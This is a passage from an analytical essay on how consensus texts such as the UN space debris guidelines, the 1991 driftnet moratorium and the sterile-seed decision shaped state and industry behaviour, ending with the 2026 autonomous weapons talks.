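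Little of this was new. The *Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee space debris mitigation guidelines* (IADC, 2002) describe "existing practices" and list earlier standards from NASA, Japan, France and Russia among their sources. The European Space Agency's yearly Space Environment Report (ESA, 2026) records that American Delta rockets began burning off leftover fuel as early as 1981, after several explosions. Europe's Ariane programme began making its spent upper stages safe in 1990.

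The best-known number in the guidelines, 25 years, also came from a national agency. It is the longest the agencies found reasonable for a dead satellite to stay in low orbit, below 2,000 kilometres, where a trace of air slowly drags satellites down. NASA had proposed that limit in the 1990s as a compromise between reducing debris and saving fuel, according to *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022), an order from the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio.

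The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) then wrote its own version. A subcommittee adopted it in early 2007, the full committee endorsed it, and the General Assembly followed on 22 December, as the United Nations records. According to UNOOSA's *COPUOS space debris mitigation guidelines*, a summary by the UN's space office, the Assembly agreed that the guidelines reflect existing practices. COPUOS's *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* fill only a few pages and leave out most of the detail:

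| Subject | Space agencies, 2002 | UN committee, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead satellites in low orbit | 25 years is a reasonable limit | Avoid "long-term presence" |
| Dead satellites in geostationary orbit | Raise them by at least 235 km, plus an amount that depends on the satellite | Avoid "long-term interference" |
| Planning | A written debris plan for each project, with a checklist of compliance | Nothing comparable |
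| Deliberate destruction that leaves long-lived debris | Do not plan or conduct it | Avoid it |

Under the UN text, an operator retiring a geostationary satellite would know only to move it higher, whereas the agencies' formula gives the distance. Geostationary satellites orbit at 35,786 kilometres, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and appear still in the sky. There is no air to drag them down, so operators retire them upwards. Sunlight can gradually push a retired satellite back towards working ones, and it pushes a large, light satellite more than a compact one. The formula therefore adds a margin to the base distance of 235 kilometres. The margin in kilometres is 1,000 times the satellite's reflectivity factor times its area in square metres, divided by its dry mass in kilograms. A satellite with a factor of 1.2, an area of 50 square metres and a dry mass of 2,000 kilograms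 needs another 30 kilometres, or 265 in all.

COPUOS said it wanted "high-level qualitative guidelines, having wider acceptance". It gave up depth to gain breadth, as the sceptics would predict, but it referred readers to the agencies' latest text for the numbers and other details.

Further talks produced 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities, which COPUOS adopted in 2019. COPUOS's *Guidelines for the Long-term Sustainability of Outer Space Activities* (2018) contains the passages on which delegations had reached consensus by the time the working group's mandate ended. The guidelines cover national regulation, safe operations, help for countries new to space, and research. ESA presents its yearly report as a response to the guideline on raising awareness, but it began publishing the report in 2017, while diplomats were still negotiating the guidelines.

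Meanwhile, the agencies kept revising their own guidelines. IADC (2025) still allows a maximum of 25 years but says the time should be "as short as practicable". Disposal should now succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, and a new section covers constellations, which are groups of satellites that work as one system.

### From guideline to licence

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, so most countries with a space industry require operators to obtain a licence. Licensing gave regulators an easy way to turn the guidelines into law.

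The French space agency adopted its own debris standard in 1999, and the agencies used it in writing the 2002 guidelines. France passed a space operations act in 2008, and a technical regulation of 2011 gave the 25-year limit legal force. France revised that regulation in June 2024, and IADC listed the new version among the sources for its 2025 text. National and international rules have borrowed from each other for more than two decades, so it is hard to say which caused the other.

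In 2004, the FCC in the United States began requiring all satellite applicants to explain how they would limit debris. Its rules included the agencies' formula for geostationary satellites, which the UN committee left out of its guidelines three years later. The rules did not include the 25-year limit, but FCC officials consistently applied it when they licensed satellites in lower orbits.

The United States issued its first fine for space debris in October 2023, to the television company Dish. Dish had promised to retire its EchoStar-7 satellite 300 kilometres above geostationary orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and Dish left it only 122 kilometres above, inside the zone the agencies want to keep clear. The fine was $150,000, which is little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The FCC acted because Dish had broken the terms of its licence, and a breach of the UN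 guidelines alone would not have led to a fine. The possibility of losing future licences probably deters companies more than a fine of this size.

In September 2022 the FCC cut the time that satellites may stay in low orbit after their missions end from 25 years to five. The rule took effect on 9 September 2024, according to the FCC, and also covers foreign satellites that serve American customers. Satellites already in orbit are exempt. Companies with FCC-approved satellites that had not yet launched got two years to adapt.

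The five-year rule is much stricter than any international text, but it required little of most companies. SpaceX, Boeing, OneWeb and Iridium supported a shorter limit. The Space Review reports that the change drew little debate because most of the industry thought the old 25-year limit was out of date. One commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, said that most new systems in low orbit do not need 25 years, according to The Washington Times (2022).

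NASA raised the strongest objections to the five-year limit. It worried about its small research satellites, which have no engines and must go wherever a larger mission goes. Its scientists had also calculated that the limit would reduce debris by only 10 per cent over 200 years, which they did not consider statistically significant. The FCC gave more weight to critics who said the calculation missed collisions in lower orbits. Fragments there fall within decades and barely affect a 200-year forecast, but they endanger working satellites in the meantime.

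Technical standards spread the same practices through contracts. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its main debris standard in 2010, and ISO's *Space systems* (2015) advises spacecraft engineers on how to apply this and related standards. ISO cannot force anyone to comply, but a customer can refuse to buy a satellite that does not meet the standards. ESA says the agencies' 2002 text was the starting point for such standards.

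French and American regulators could not have taken their numbers from the UN guidelines, which contain none. The UN version should matter most in countries outside the agencies' committee. Algeria, which then had two satellites, reported in UNOOSA's *Compendium on Space Debris Mitigation Standards* (2018) that it had no national rules but was considering some. Countries like Algeria account for a small part of the traffic in orbit.

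ESA goes further and has applied a five-year limit to its own missions since 2023. Engineers from outside each project check its plans, and only ESA's director general can grant an exemption. Even a binding rule can take years to change a design, though. *Status of ESA Missions Compliance and Evolution of Requirements* (Letizia, de Courson and colleagues, 2026) found that only 57 per cent of missions were closely aligned with the new approach. Fewer than half of the satellite projects it examined met the requirement to make satellites easier to remove if they fail. Most projects also put off checking a new rule on protecting dark skies for astronomers until ESA released software for the purpose.

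### What ESA's figures show

ESA uses tracking data to estimate when each satellite stopped working and how long it will stay in orbit. Of the low-orbit satellites under 1,000 kilograms that have ended their missions since 2020, between 86 and 99 per cent, depending on the weight class, were in orbits that met the 25-year limit without further action. ESA reports that 57 per cent of heavier satellites met the limit, but this includes satellites that moved to comply. Only about 41 per cent operated in orbits low enough to comply without moving.

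Operators have improved more visibly in how they dispose of rocket stages. In a controlled re-entry, an operator fires the engine to bring a stage down over empty ocean. The share of stages brought down this way rose from 10 per cent to over 65 per cent in a decade.

Geostationary orbit offers a clearer test, because a satellite can leave it only if its operator spends fuel that could have kept it earning money. Over the last decade, operators tried to clear the zone in 85 to 100 per cent of cases each year, and succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent. The success rate has generally risen, with setbacks in 2015 and 2022. This is some of the best evidence that operators will bear a cost to follow a debris guideline, although they also have a selfish reason to do so, since they often want to put a replacement in the same place.

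Accidental break-ups in orbit have not become less frequent. They averaged 9.8 a year over the last 20 years, compared with 9.3 a year over the whole space age. Many more objects are now in orbit, so the risk for each one has probably fallen. Break-ups in which at least half the fragments last more than ten years have become rarer, averaging 1.5 a year over the last 20 years compared with 2.3 over the whole space age. But some new designs still break up. The upper stage of China's Long March 6A, which first flew in 2022, has broken up violently soon after launch several times, although China's space agency had joined the consensus on preventing explosions 20 years earlier.

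ESA still considers compliance too low for a sustainable environment. If present behaviour continues for 200 years, the risk from debris would reach four times the level in ESA's benchmark, which assumes the launch traffic of 2014 and a 90 per cent success rate for disposals. Debris would probably increase even if all launches stopped today, because old objects would keep colliding. Objects that no longer work account for 96 per cent of the present risk in low orbit, and spent rocket stages alone for 65 per cent. The guidelines mainly cover new missions and do little about debris from earlier ones.

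### Flying low and taking action

A satellite can meet the 25-year limit without its operator doing anything, so the overall compliance rate says little about effort. ESA's categories make it possible to separate the two. Take 1,000 satellites that weigh between 100 and 1,000 kilograms and ended their missions since 2020. In ESA's proportions:

- 400 flew low enough to comply and took no action
- 510 flew low enough but took action to come down sooner
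- 3 made a controlled re-entry
- 7 flew too high but moved to an orbit that complied
- 9 flew too high, tried to move and fell short
- 71 flew too high and did not try

In total, 920 of the 1,000 complied. But of the 87 that we know flew too high, only seven brought themselves within the limit, or 8 per cent. If the three controlled re-entries also started too high, which ESA's categories leave open, the share is 11 per cent. The same calculation for heavier satellites gives a very different comparison:

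| Measure | 100–1,000 kg | Over 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Met the 25-year limit by any route | 92% | 57% |
| Took action and met the limit | 52% | 19% |
| Flew too high, but took action and met the limit | 8–11% | 12–26% |

The lighter satellites did far better on the first two measures but slightly worse than the heavier ones on the third, where both did badly. The same data include a figure of 92 per cent that could be used to praise the guidelines and one of 8 per cent that could be used to criticise them.

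The first measure suits a forecast of debris, because the risk of collision depends on how long a dead satellite stays up, whatever its operator intended. The third comes closer to testing whether operators do something costly because a guideline calls for it. But it leaves out the 510 satellites that came down earlier than they had to, and those early descents may be the most useful change of all. It also leaves out operators who chose a low orbit to comply.

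Compliance also depends on the length of the limit. With a five-year limit, it falls from 57 to 40 per cent for heavy satellites and from 88 to 67 per cent for satellites between 10 and 100 kilograms.

Some of what operators do is missing from all these measures. COPUOS called draining a dead satellite's fuel tanks and batteries the most effective way to prevent debris, but tracking cannot reliably show whether an operator has done it. ESA also deliberately leaves each object's owner out of its report, so readers cannot use it to compare companies under French or American law with those in countries that have no debris rules.

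### Why operators improved

Much of the improvement comes from constellations, whose operators had commercial reasons to fly them low. A lower orbit shortens the delay in an internet connection and reduces the power a satellite needs to send signals to the ground. ESA finds that almost 90 per cent of constellation satellites operate in orbits that meet the 25-year limit naturally.

The guidelines may, however, have influenced which orbits operators chose. Darren McKnight, a debris specialist, told the FCC that the 25-year limit encouraged companies to put new satellites below about 650 kilometres, where they comply without effort. He was criticising the limit, because it also encouraged operators to leave dead hardware there, among working satellites. If he is right, the owners of some of the 400 satellites that did nothing had already responded to the guideline by choosing a low orbit. In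 2018 SpaceX asked to move more than 1,500 planned satellites from about 1,150 kilometres down to 550. It cited both faster natural re-entry and shorter signal delays, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

Constellation owners have another motive to comply, which is fear of collisions. If a company has thousands of satellites at one altitude, its debris is most likely to hit its own satellites. Debris from a single large satellite mostly endangers other operators, which may help explain why heavy satellites comply less often than constellation satellites, although the guidelines apply to both. Heavy satellites may also comply less often because their designs are older. A large satellite that retired in 2020 may have been designed before 2007, or even before 2002.

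One company's decisions can also change the global figures. In 2018 and 2019 Iridium brought down dozens of its old communications satellites from about 780 kilometres, where they would otherwise have stayed for many decades, and the rate of successful disposal in ESA's statistics rose noticeably. The guidelines called for this, but Iridium's need for American licences, or its loss of a working satellite in a 2009 collision with a dead Russian one, could also have been reason enough.

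The same caution applies to rocket stages, because the share of controlled re-entries can rise without any company changing its practice. Suppose one company makes 10 of the world's 100 launches and brings down all its stages, while its competitors bring down none. If it later makes 195 of 300 launches, the share rises from 10 to 65 per cent. SpaceX, which routinely brings down its upper stages after launches to low orbit, made about half of the world's launches in 2025, up from fewer than a tenth in 2015. ESA links part of the actual rise in controlled re-entries to constellation launches.

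Regulation's effect on operators is the easiest to trace, because licences record what companies promised. The guidelines' influence is also clearest in regulation, through the 25-year limit and the geostationary formula. But both came from the space agencies, and American regulators were already using the agencies' work before the UN committee finished its version. The General Assembly's endorsement therefore changed little about what the main space powers did. It may have made licence conditions easier to defend as a worldwide norm, though companies raised few objections to them anyway.

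### The weapon tests of 2019 and 2021

Military tests are harder to reconcile with the guidelines than disposal is, because a government has to destroy a satellite to show that it can. Under the fourth UN guideline, states should avoid deliberate destruction that creates long-lived debris. If a break-up is "necessary", they should carry it out low enough for the fragments to fall out of orbit soon. COPUOS did not define "necessary" or "long-lived", so each government can decide what they mean.

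On 27 March 2019 India hit one of its own satellites with a missile at an altitude of just under 300 kilometres. The government said it had chosen a low orbit so that the debris would fall within weeks. Most of it did, but the impact threw some fragments above the International Space Station, and a few stayed in orbit for more than two years.

Russia's test was more dangerous. On 15 November 2021 it destroyed Kosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, at about 480 kilometres, and created more than 1,500 fragments large enough to track. The crew of the space station, including two Russians, sheltered in their capsules. Russia denied that the fragments posed any threat. ESA (2025) reports that re-entries of the debris peaked in 2022 and have since declined.

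India can plausibly say that it followed the guideline. Russia can argue that fragments which mostly fall out of orbit within a few years are not "long-lived", at least compared with the 25-year limit for ordinary satellites. The exception therefore covers much of what a government would want to do, even when the debris endangers its own astronauts.

Both tests took place far lower than China's test of January 2007, which was at about 850 kilometres. China's space agency had accepted the 2002 guidelines just over four years earlier. ESA still counts fragments from the Chinese test as a separate source of close approaches to working satellites. The lower altitudes of the later tests fit the UN guideline, and India's stated reason for testing low matches the guideline's wording. But India and Russia had other reasons to test lower, since foreign governments had criticised China harshly and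 both countries have their own satellites to protect.

Deliberate break-ups made up about 2 per cent of all break-ups in the last ten years, compared with almost 9 per cent over the whole space age. The space-age figure includes Soviet spy satellites that routinely blew themselves up at the end of their missions. Neither test led COPUOS to narrow the exception by consensus, and the General Assembly put its 2022 resolution on destructive missile tests to a vote.

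## Three consensus texts followed by large changes: space law, driftnets and sterile seeds

Space law, driftnets and sterile seeds are better examples for defenders of consensus texts than the cyber norms or the debris guidelines. No government has claimed the Moon since the General Assembly's space declaration of 1963. The large Asian driftnet fleets left the Pacific high seas by the deadline the Assembly set in 1991. In 2000, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity advised against seeds engineered to be sterile, and nobody has sold any. But each text had powerful help, and in two cases governments or companies had little to give up.

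### The space declaration of 1963

Sputnik, the first satellite, crossed dozens of countries in October 1957 without their permission, and none protested. The United States had its own reason not to object, since it was developing satellites to photograph the Soviet Union. In December 1961 the Assembly adopted a resolution holding that international law applies in space and that no state may appropriate the Moon or planets.

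The two space powers disagreed about much of the rest. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would reserve space for governments and outlaw spying from orbit. The United States preferred a declaration and wanted to allow private companies and its own spy satellites. By late 1963 the Soviet Union had spy satellites too, and it dropped its demand for a ban on spying. The two governments also compromised on companies, agreeing that they could operate in space if their governments authorised and supervised them and took responsibility for what they did.

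They also reached an understanding on weapons. In September 1962 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said his country had no plans to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered an agreement to keep them out. In October 1963 the Assembly called on all states to keep such weapons out of orbit, and on 13 December it unanimously adopted the Declaration of Legal Principles. The declaration also covered liability for damage, ownership of space objects and help for astronauts in distress.

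Most of these principles reappeared, many almost word for word, in the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967. Three years is very fast for a voluntary text to become a treaty. The treaty also made the ban on orbiting weapons of mass destruction binding and prohibited military bases on the Moon.

Bin Cheng, a lawyer at University College London, asked whether states had needed the treaty at all. Customary law normally requires both settled practice and *opinio juris*, the belief among states that a rule binds them. In *United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space* (1965), Cheng argued that practice is only evidence of that belief, so a rule could become "instant" customary law on the day all states clearly declare that it binds them. He did not think the 1963 declaration met this standard, because under its wording states only "should be guided" by the principles.

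The American and Soviet statements came closer to meeting it. The United States told the Assembly that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, and the Soviet Union said it would respect them. But governments often vote for wording they would refuse to accept as law, and treating their votes as binding might make them more reluctant to join a consensus. In 1969 the International Court of Justice accepted that customary law can form quickly but still required "extensive and virtually uniform" practice.

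Arguably, the declaration only recorded what the two powers had already decided. Neither could have occupied the Moon in 1963, and land-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate than warheads in orbit. The Soviet Union also found a way around the weapons ban in the late 1960s, when it tested a missile designed to enter orbit and drop its warhead before completing a full circuit. The US government said publicly that this did not violate the treaty.

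This reading explains why the powers agreed to the principles in 1963, but not why they kept to them once doing so meant giving something up. American astronauts reached the Moon in 1969, when no other country could have contested a claim. That year Congress required astronauts on American-funded missions to plant only the US flag, but added that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars. By then a separate treaty had set out the 1963 principle on liability in more detail.

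The compromise on companies has probably had the largest practical effect. In 1963 there was hardly any private space industry, so the promise to supervise it required almost nothing of governments. That promise now underlies the satellite licences through which regulators impose debris rules. The theory of shallow agreements is based on what a text requires when governments sign it, so it doesn't account for obligations that grow with an industry.

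### The driftnet fleets before the moratorium

Driftnets were already a large business when the Assembly took them up. The nets caught squid and tuna but also dolphins, seabirds and turtles, and a single vessel could set up to 40 kilometres of them. Huppert and Mittleman, two researchers at the University of Washington, visited Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as the fishery was closing. Huppert and Mittleman (1993), in *Economic Effects of the United Nations Moratorium on High Seas Driftnet Fishing*, give these figures for vessels licensed or active in the North Pacific squid fishery:

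| Year | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 534 | 14 | 44 | 592 |
| 1988 | 463 | 140 | 179 | 782 |
| 1991 | 454 | 142 | 110 | 706 |
| 1992 | 426 | 139 | 64 | 629 |
| From 1993 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row gives the official position. The table leaves out some tuna vessels, including 113 Taiwanese boats in the Indian Ocean in 1991. Press estimates of the whole Pacific fleet reached 1,000 vessels.

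The fleet lost about 25 vessels a year between 1988 and 1991 because of ageing boats, high Japanese wages and the threat of sanctions. At that rate it would have lasted until nearly 2020, but it ended in a single year.

### How the Assembly reached a ban

Pressure for a ban began in the South Pacific, where island governments feared that driftnet fleets would wipe out albacore tuna. In 1989 they adopted a regional treaty against nets longer than 2.5 kilometres. None of the Asian fishing powers joined it, but Japan cut its fleet in the region from 60 vessels to 20 that November, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drift-Net Fishing to Be Banned in S. Pacific*. Japan's remaining vessels left the following year, and Taiwan's fleet left in 1991.

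At the UN in December 1989, the United States proposed a worldwide moratorium on driftnet fishing, while Japan proposed more research and milder limits. Their compromise, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 44/225* (1989), called for a moratorium by 30 June 1992 but exempted any region where "statistically sound analysis" supported effective conservation measures. Officials in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took this to mean that they could keep fishing if they supplied enough data, so they paid for observers on their boats.

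The data helped their opponents. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Argue Against Ban on Drift Nets* reported that observers covered 10 per cent of the Japanese fleet in 1990 and counted 1,758 dead whales and dolphins and more than 30,000 seabirds. The United States and its allies wanted proof that the nets did no serious harm, which was almost impossible to provide. Yeong Gong, who directed South Korea's fisheries research institute, complained to Huppert and Mittleman that these countries did not hold their own fisheries to that standard.

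The resolution of 20 December 1991 dropped the exception. The UN General Assembly (1991) called for a 50 per cent cut in driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and a complete stop on the high seas by 31 December 1992. It acknowledged that fishing communities would suffer. The Japanese industry estimated its losses at $770 million a year, and Taiwan's distant-water driftnet catch in 1991 was worth about $306 million. The resolution called for a much larger change than anything in the cyber norms or the debris guidelines.

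### What American pressure contributed

Japan and Taiwan had already made the main decisions before the UN adopted the resolution. Taiwan had announced in August 1991 that it would phase out the nets. Japan's cabinet approved a moratorium on 26 November, one day after a compromise with the United States at the UN, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Environmentalists Finally Hook Japan to End the Use of Drift Net Fishing* (1991). Japan also withdrew its rival draft and co-sponsored the resolution, the Bangor Daily News reported.

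The United States had been threatening the trade of countries that used driftnets. In 1989 it certified South Korea and Taiwan for possible sanctions because they had not agreed to monitoring, and both then signed agreements. In August 1991 the US Senate passed a bill to ban seafood imports from countries that kept using the nets. South Korea held out the longest. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Pressed to Ban Drift Nets* (1991) quotes a South Korean diplomat in Washington, who said his country's old boats would be fit only for hauling "garbage and waste". South Korea still stopped using the nets on time.

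Congress put the threat into a law of November 1992 that was expressly meant to enforce the UN moratorium. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2013), one of the agency's yearly reports to Congress, sets out the steps. Once the commerce secretary identifies a country whose vessels use the nets on the high seas:

- the United States closes its ports to that country's driftnet vessels
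- the president opens talks within 30 days
- if the talks fail after 90 days, the president must order a ban on imports of the country's fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment
- if the country still has not stopped after six months, the president may ban other imports

The sceptics therefore believe that the United States ended the fishery and the resolution recorded that success. Taiwan is good evidence for this view because it was not a UN member and had no vote on the resolution, but depended heavily on trade with the United States. It bought back 93 vessels to sink as artificial reefs.

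Huppert and Mittleman nevertheless call the resolution the most critical influence on the fleet. The officials they interviewed said that decisions about phasing out the fleets came only after the Assembly adopted it. That conflicts with the announcements of August and November, but may be true of practical decisions about licences, compensation and conversion. In 1992 South Korea converted 34 of its 139 licensed vessels, and Taiwan cut its Indian Ocean fleet from 113 vessels to 31.

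The resolution also had effects that American pressure alone could not easily have produced. It gave all three fleets the same deadline, so none had to stop while its competitors kept fishing. It probably also made sanctions easier to defend. In 1991 a GATT panel had ruled against an American ban on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, but an import ban that enforced a standard accepted by every UN member looked less like protectionism. Some Taiwanese owners were suspected of using the Chinese flag to evade the driftnet ban, and in 1993 China agreed to let American officers board its vessels to enforce the resolution.

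The driftnet case therefore supports the sceptics on enforcement but contradicts their claim that states agree only to what requires little sacrifice. Japan had the largest fleet, yet it co-sponsored the text that closed that fleet down. Underdal's law did not hold here because the United States could make refusing worse for Japan than agreeing.

### Italy and the limits of the resolution

Italy was subject to the same resolution but faced no early threat. Its boats caught swordfish in the Mediterranean with nets as long as 9 kilometres, and their crews insisted that shorter ones would not pay. In 1992 the European Community made a 2.5-kilometre limit binding on its members. Yet about 650 Italian vessels were still using large driftnets in 1996, according to the United Nations secretary-general's report *Law of the Sea* (1996). That spring a European patrol inspected 16 Italian vessels and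 found illegal nets on 15. In the same report, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization said that nobody had reported Asian vessels using large driftnets in 1995–96. But the United States reported finding a Taiwanese boat doing so in the North Pacific in July 1996, and Greenpeace cited an Italian government report of Japanese and South Korean boats with such nets in the Mediterranean.

American environmental groups sued the US government for failing to act against Italy over driftnet fishing. In 1995 a US trade court found Italy in breach of the driftnet law, which obliged the Clinton administration to start the sanctions process. Neither government wanted a trade dispute, and in July 1996 Italy promised to end the practice. Donald Rothwell, in his chapter on the driftnet ban in Dinah Shelton's *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), puts the cost of converting the Italian fleet at $235 million.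 Caddell cites that figure in *The prohibition of driftnet fishing in European Community waters* and reports that Italian crews went on using long nets afterwards, and that Italy authorised a very similar net under another name.

From 2002 the European Union banned driftnets of any length for tuna, swordfish and several other species, but evasion continued. Caddell concludes that national courts and officials, together with American pressure, did more to stop it than the EU's slow legal procedures. This binding rule worked no better than the voluntary one had, because for years evaders faced little penalty.

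### Patrols and later sightings

American, Canadian, Japanese and Russian patrols have looked for driftnets in the North Pacific since the early 1990s. In July 1995 a US Coast Guard cutter chased a stateless vessel for five days before seizing it. Its Taiwanese captain got six months in jail and an $8,000 fine.

The North Pacific Anadromous Fish Commission's *Detected and Apprehended HSDN Vessels* lists 50 vessels that patrols detected driftnetting for salmon between 1993 and 2025. Patrols apprehended 22 of them and have detected none since 2018. The list omits most of the later offenders, which fished for squid, tuna and sharks. The wider count in the National Marine Fisheries Service's report rose from 5 sightings in 2002 to 98 in 2006, then fell to none in 2013.

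The peak in sightings may reflect better searching. In 2005 Japan began patrolling the far north-west in autumn and immediately found 11 vessels. Patrols may also have counted some boats more than once. But even if all 98 sightings in 2006 were of different vessels, they would equal only 14 per cent of the 1991 fleet. Some boats may have learned to avoid the patrols, but a fleet of several hundred would be hard to hide.

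The patrols now look for every kind of illegal fishing. In 2026 the American cutter's crew spent 25 days in the area, boarded eight vessels and found three possible breaches of regional fishing rules, according to Seapower (2026). The US government no longer publishes a separate yearly driftnet report; a 2023 law moved the subject into a broader report published every two years, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Annual Driftnet Reports to Congress*.

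Driftnets continued to harm wildlife after the Pacific fleets ended. The resolution covers only the high seas, and in the Indian Ocean many boats use driftnets within 200 nautical miles of the coast, where each country makes its own rules. *Bycatch in drift gillnet fisheries* (Elliott, Kiszka and colleagues, 2024) reports that such nets take about 30 per cent of the ocean's tuna catch and that gillnets there have killed several million small dolphins and other cetaceans over a few decades. According to a workshop paper from the region's tuna commission (IOTC, 2022), about 21 countries use drift gillnets, and some have vessels that break the UN moratorium. In 2017 the IOTC extended its ban on large driftnets to coastal zones, but Pakistan objected and is exempt.

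Some lawyers believe the driftnet moratorium has become customary law. Caddell finds this convincing because almost every state able to use the nets on the high seas has accepted the limits. The claim is stronger than the one Cheng examined because years of practice support it. However, nearly all the later resolutions and patrols also came from governments that already opposed the nets.

### Seeds engineered to be sterile

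In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton seed company, received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. The plants would yield normally, but farmers could not replant seed from the harvest. Campaigners named the method "Terminator". They feared that it would make poor farmers dependent on seed companies and that pollen from the plants would spoil neighbours' seed.

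The companies made promises about sterile seeds before governments acted. In October 1999 Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised not to commercialise them. The president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large funder of crop research, had urged it to make that promise. AstraZeneca made a similar promise. An international network of public crop research centres had already said it would keep the technology out of its seeds.

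In Nairobi in May 2000, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended by consensus that governments approve no field tests of plants engineered to produce sterile seeds until "appropriate scientific data" could justify the tests. They also recommended that governments approve no commercial use until open studies had assessed the effects on nature, farmers and food supplies. The decision sets no deadline and does not define what data would be sufficient. It does not cover the United States, which never joined the convention.

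India and Brazil, two large farming countries, went further than the decision. India's 2001 plant variety law bars the registration of seeds that contain sterile-seed technology, and Brazil banned the technology's use, sale and patenting in 2005. The decision may have encouraged both countries, but India's government had already declared its opposition in 1998.

Sceptics can argue that governments restricted a product that nobody was selling and that companies had already given up. Its market was also uncertain. Farmers who grow hybrid maize already buy new seed every year, because saved seed yields less. In the United States, companies can sue farmers who replant patented soybeans. Sterility would have been worth most in crops such as cotton, wheat and soybeans, and in countries where companies could not enforce patents, which were also the countries where farmers' opposition was strongest.

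Some governments later tried to loosen the decision, which weakens this reading, because they would hardly have spent effort on a rule that made no difference. At a preparatory meeting in early 2006, Australia, Canada and New Zealand supported wording that would have let regulators consider field tests case by case. Farmers' groups protested at the full conference in Curitiba, Brazil, that March, and members reaffirmed the 2000 decision without the new wording. Monsanto bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007 and obtained the patent rights, but no sterile seeds have reached farmers.

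The text probably did more to discourage a second attempt to sell sterile seeds than to stop the first. It is hard to say how much more, because companies rarely publish their reasons for quietly dropping a product.

### Conditions for success

| Condition | Space declaration, 1963 | Driftnet resolution, 1991 | Sterile-seed decision, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of target | Clear on territorial claims, general on most other subjects | Clear, though the 2.5 km limit came from other rules | Clear on the product, vague on what data would lift the restriction |
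| Actors to persuade | Two space powers | Three Asian fleets, then Italy | A few seed companies and national regulators |
| Deadline | None | Half by 30 June 1992, all by 31 December | None |
| Monitoring | Launches were easy to detect, their cargo was not | Ships, aircraft and port inspections | National approval of field tests, no international checks |
| Outside pressure | Rivalry between the two powers | US trade sanctions, Pacific islands, campaigners | Farmers' groups, campaigners, a research funder |
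| Commercial stakes | Almost none at first | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Possibly large, but no product on sale |

All three texts depended on only a few governments or companies, but the other conditions varied. A deadline was not essential, since two of the texts had none. It mattered more for the driftnet resolution, the only one that had to close a working industry. The deadline gave governments a year to compensate owners and gave Congress a date from which to count violations.

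Outside pressure was strongest where the commercial stakes were highest. Three cases are too few to calculate how much each condition contributed, and defenders choose these cases because they turned out well. Italy offers a partial check. It had the same clear target and deadline as Japan, and inspectors could easily find its boats, but its fleet kept using driftnets. Italy faced no serious threat of sanctions until 1995, and its government also feared unrest in the southern ports, where crews had blockaded a strait.

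The driftnet and seed texts also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to use the technology. Under the seed decision, field tests wait until there is adequate data. The Assembly set a similar condition for driftnets in 1989 and removed it when the data did not satisfy the nets' opponents. If governments had instead required proof of harm first, the fleets and companies could have continued while scientists argued.

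Members of the biodiversity convention have never agreed on a voting rule for such matters, so they decide by consensus. This usually favours governments that oppose new restrictions. But once the restriction on sterile seeds was in place, consensus protected it, because Australia, Canada and New Zealand needed every member's consent to weaken it.

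## Whether votes and smaller groups achieve more than consensus

The consensus rule protected an existing restriction on sterile seeds, but it more often helps governments that oppose new restrictions. Critics argue that consensus gives a veto to the states whose conduct prompted the talks, and that willing states should outvote them or make their own treaty.

Underdal's law predicts that a text adopted by consensus will be only as strong as the least willing party accepts. Critics of consensus also think that supporters of a rule can spend years giving up wording to win over a government that never intended to agree, and that has little reason to offer anything in return because nobody can outvote it. In their view, that government can then present the weak text as the standard everyone chose.

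The Arms Trade Treaty is good evidence for the critics of consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at the UN conference that had negotiated it. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. The vote saved the treaty, but the two largest arms exporters of the time did not join. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia never signed.

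### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. For more than a decade, governments have discussed them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Members add rules through protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. They adopted the latest one in 2003.

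The members' instructions to their expert group had changed slowly. In December 2021 they asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 to "formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", reflects doubts that lawyers already had about what the members had agreed on.

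By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's elements, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that in October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 30 days spread over two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

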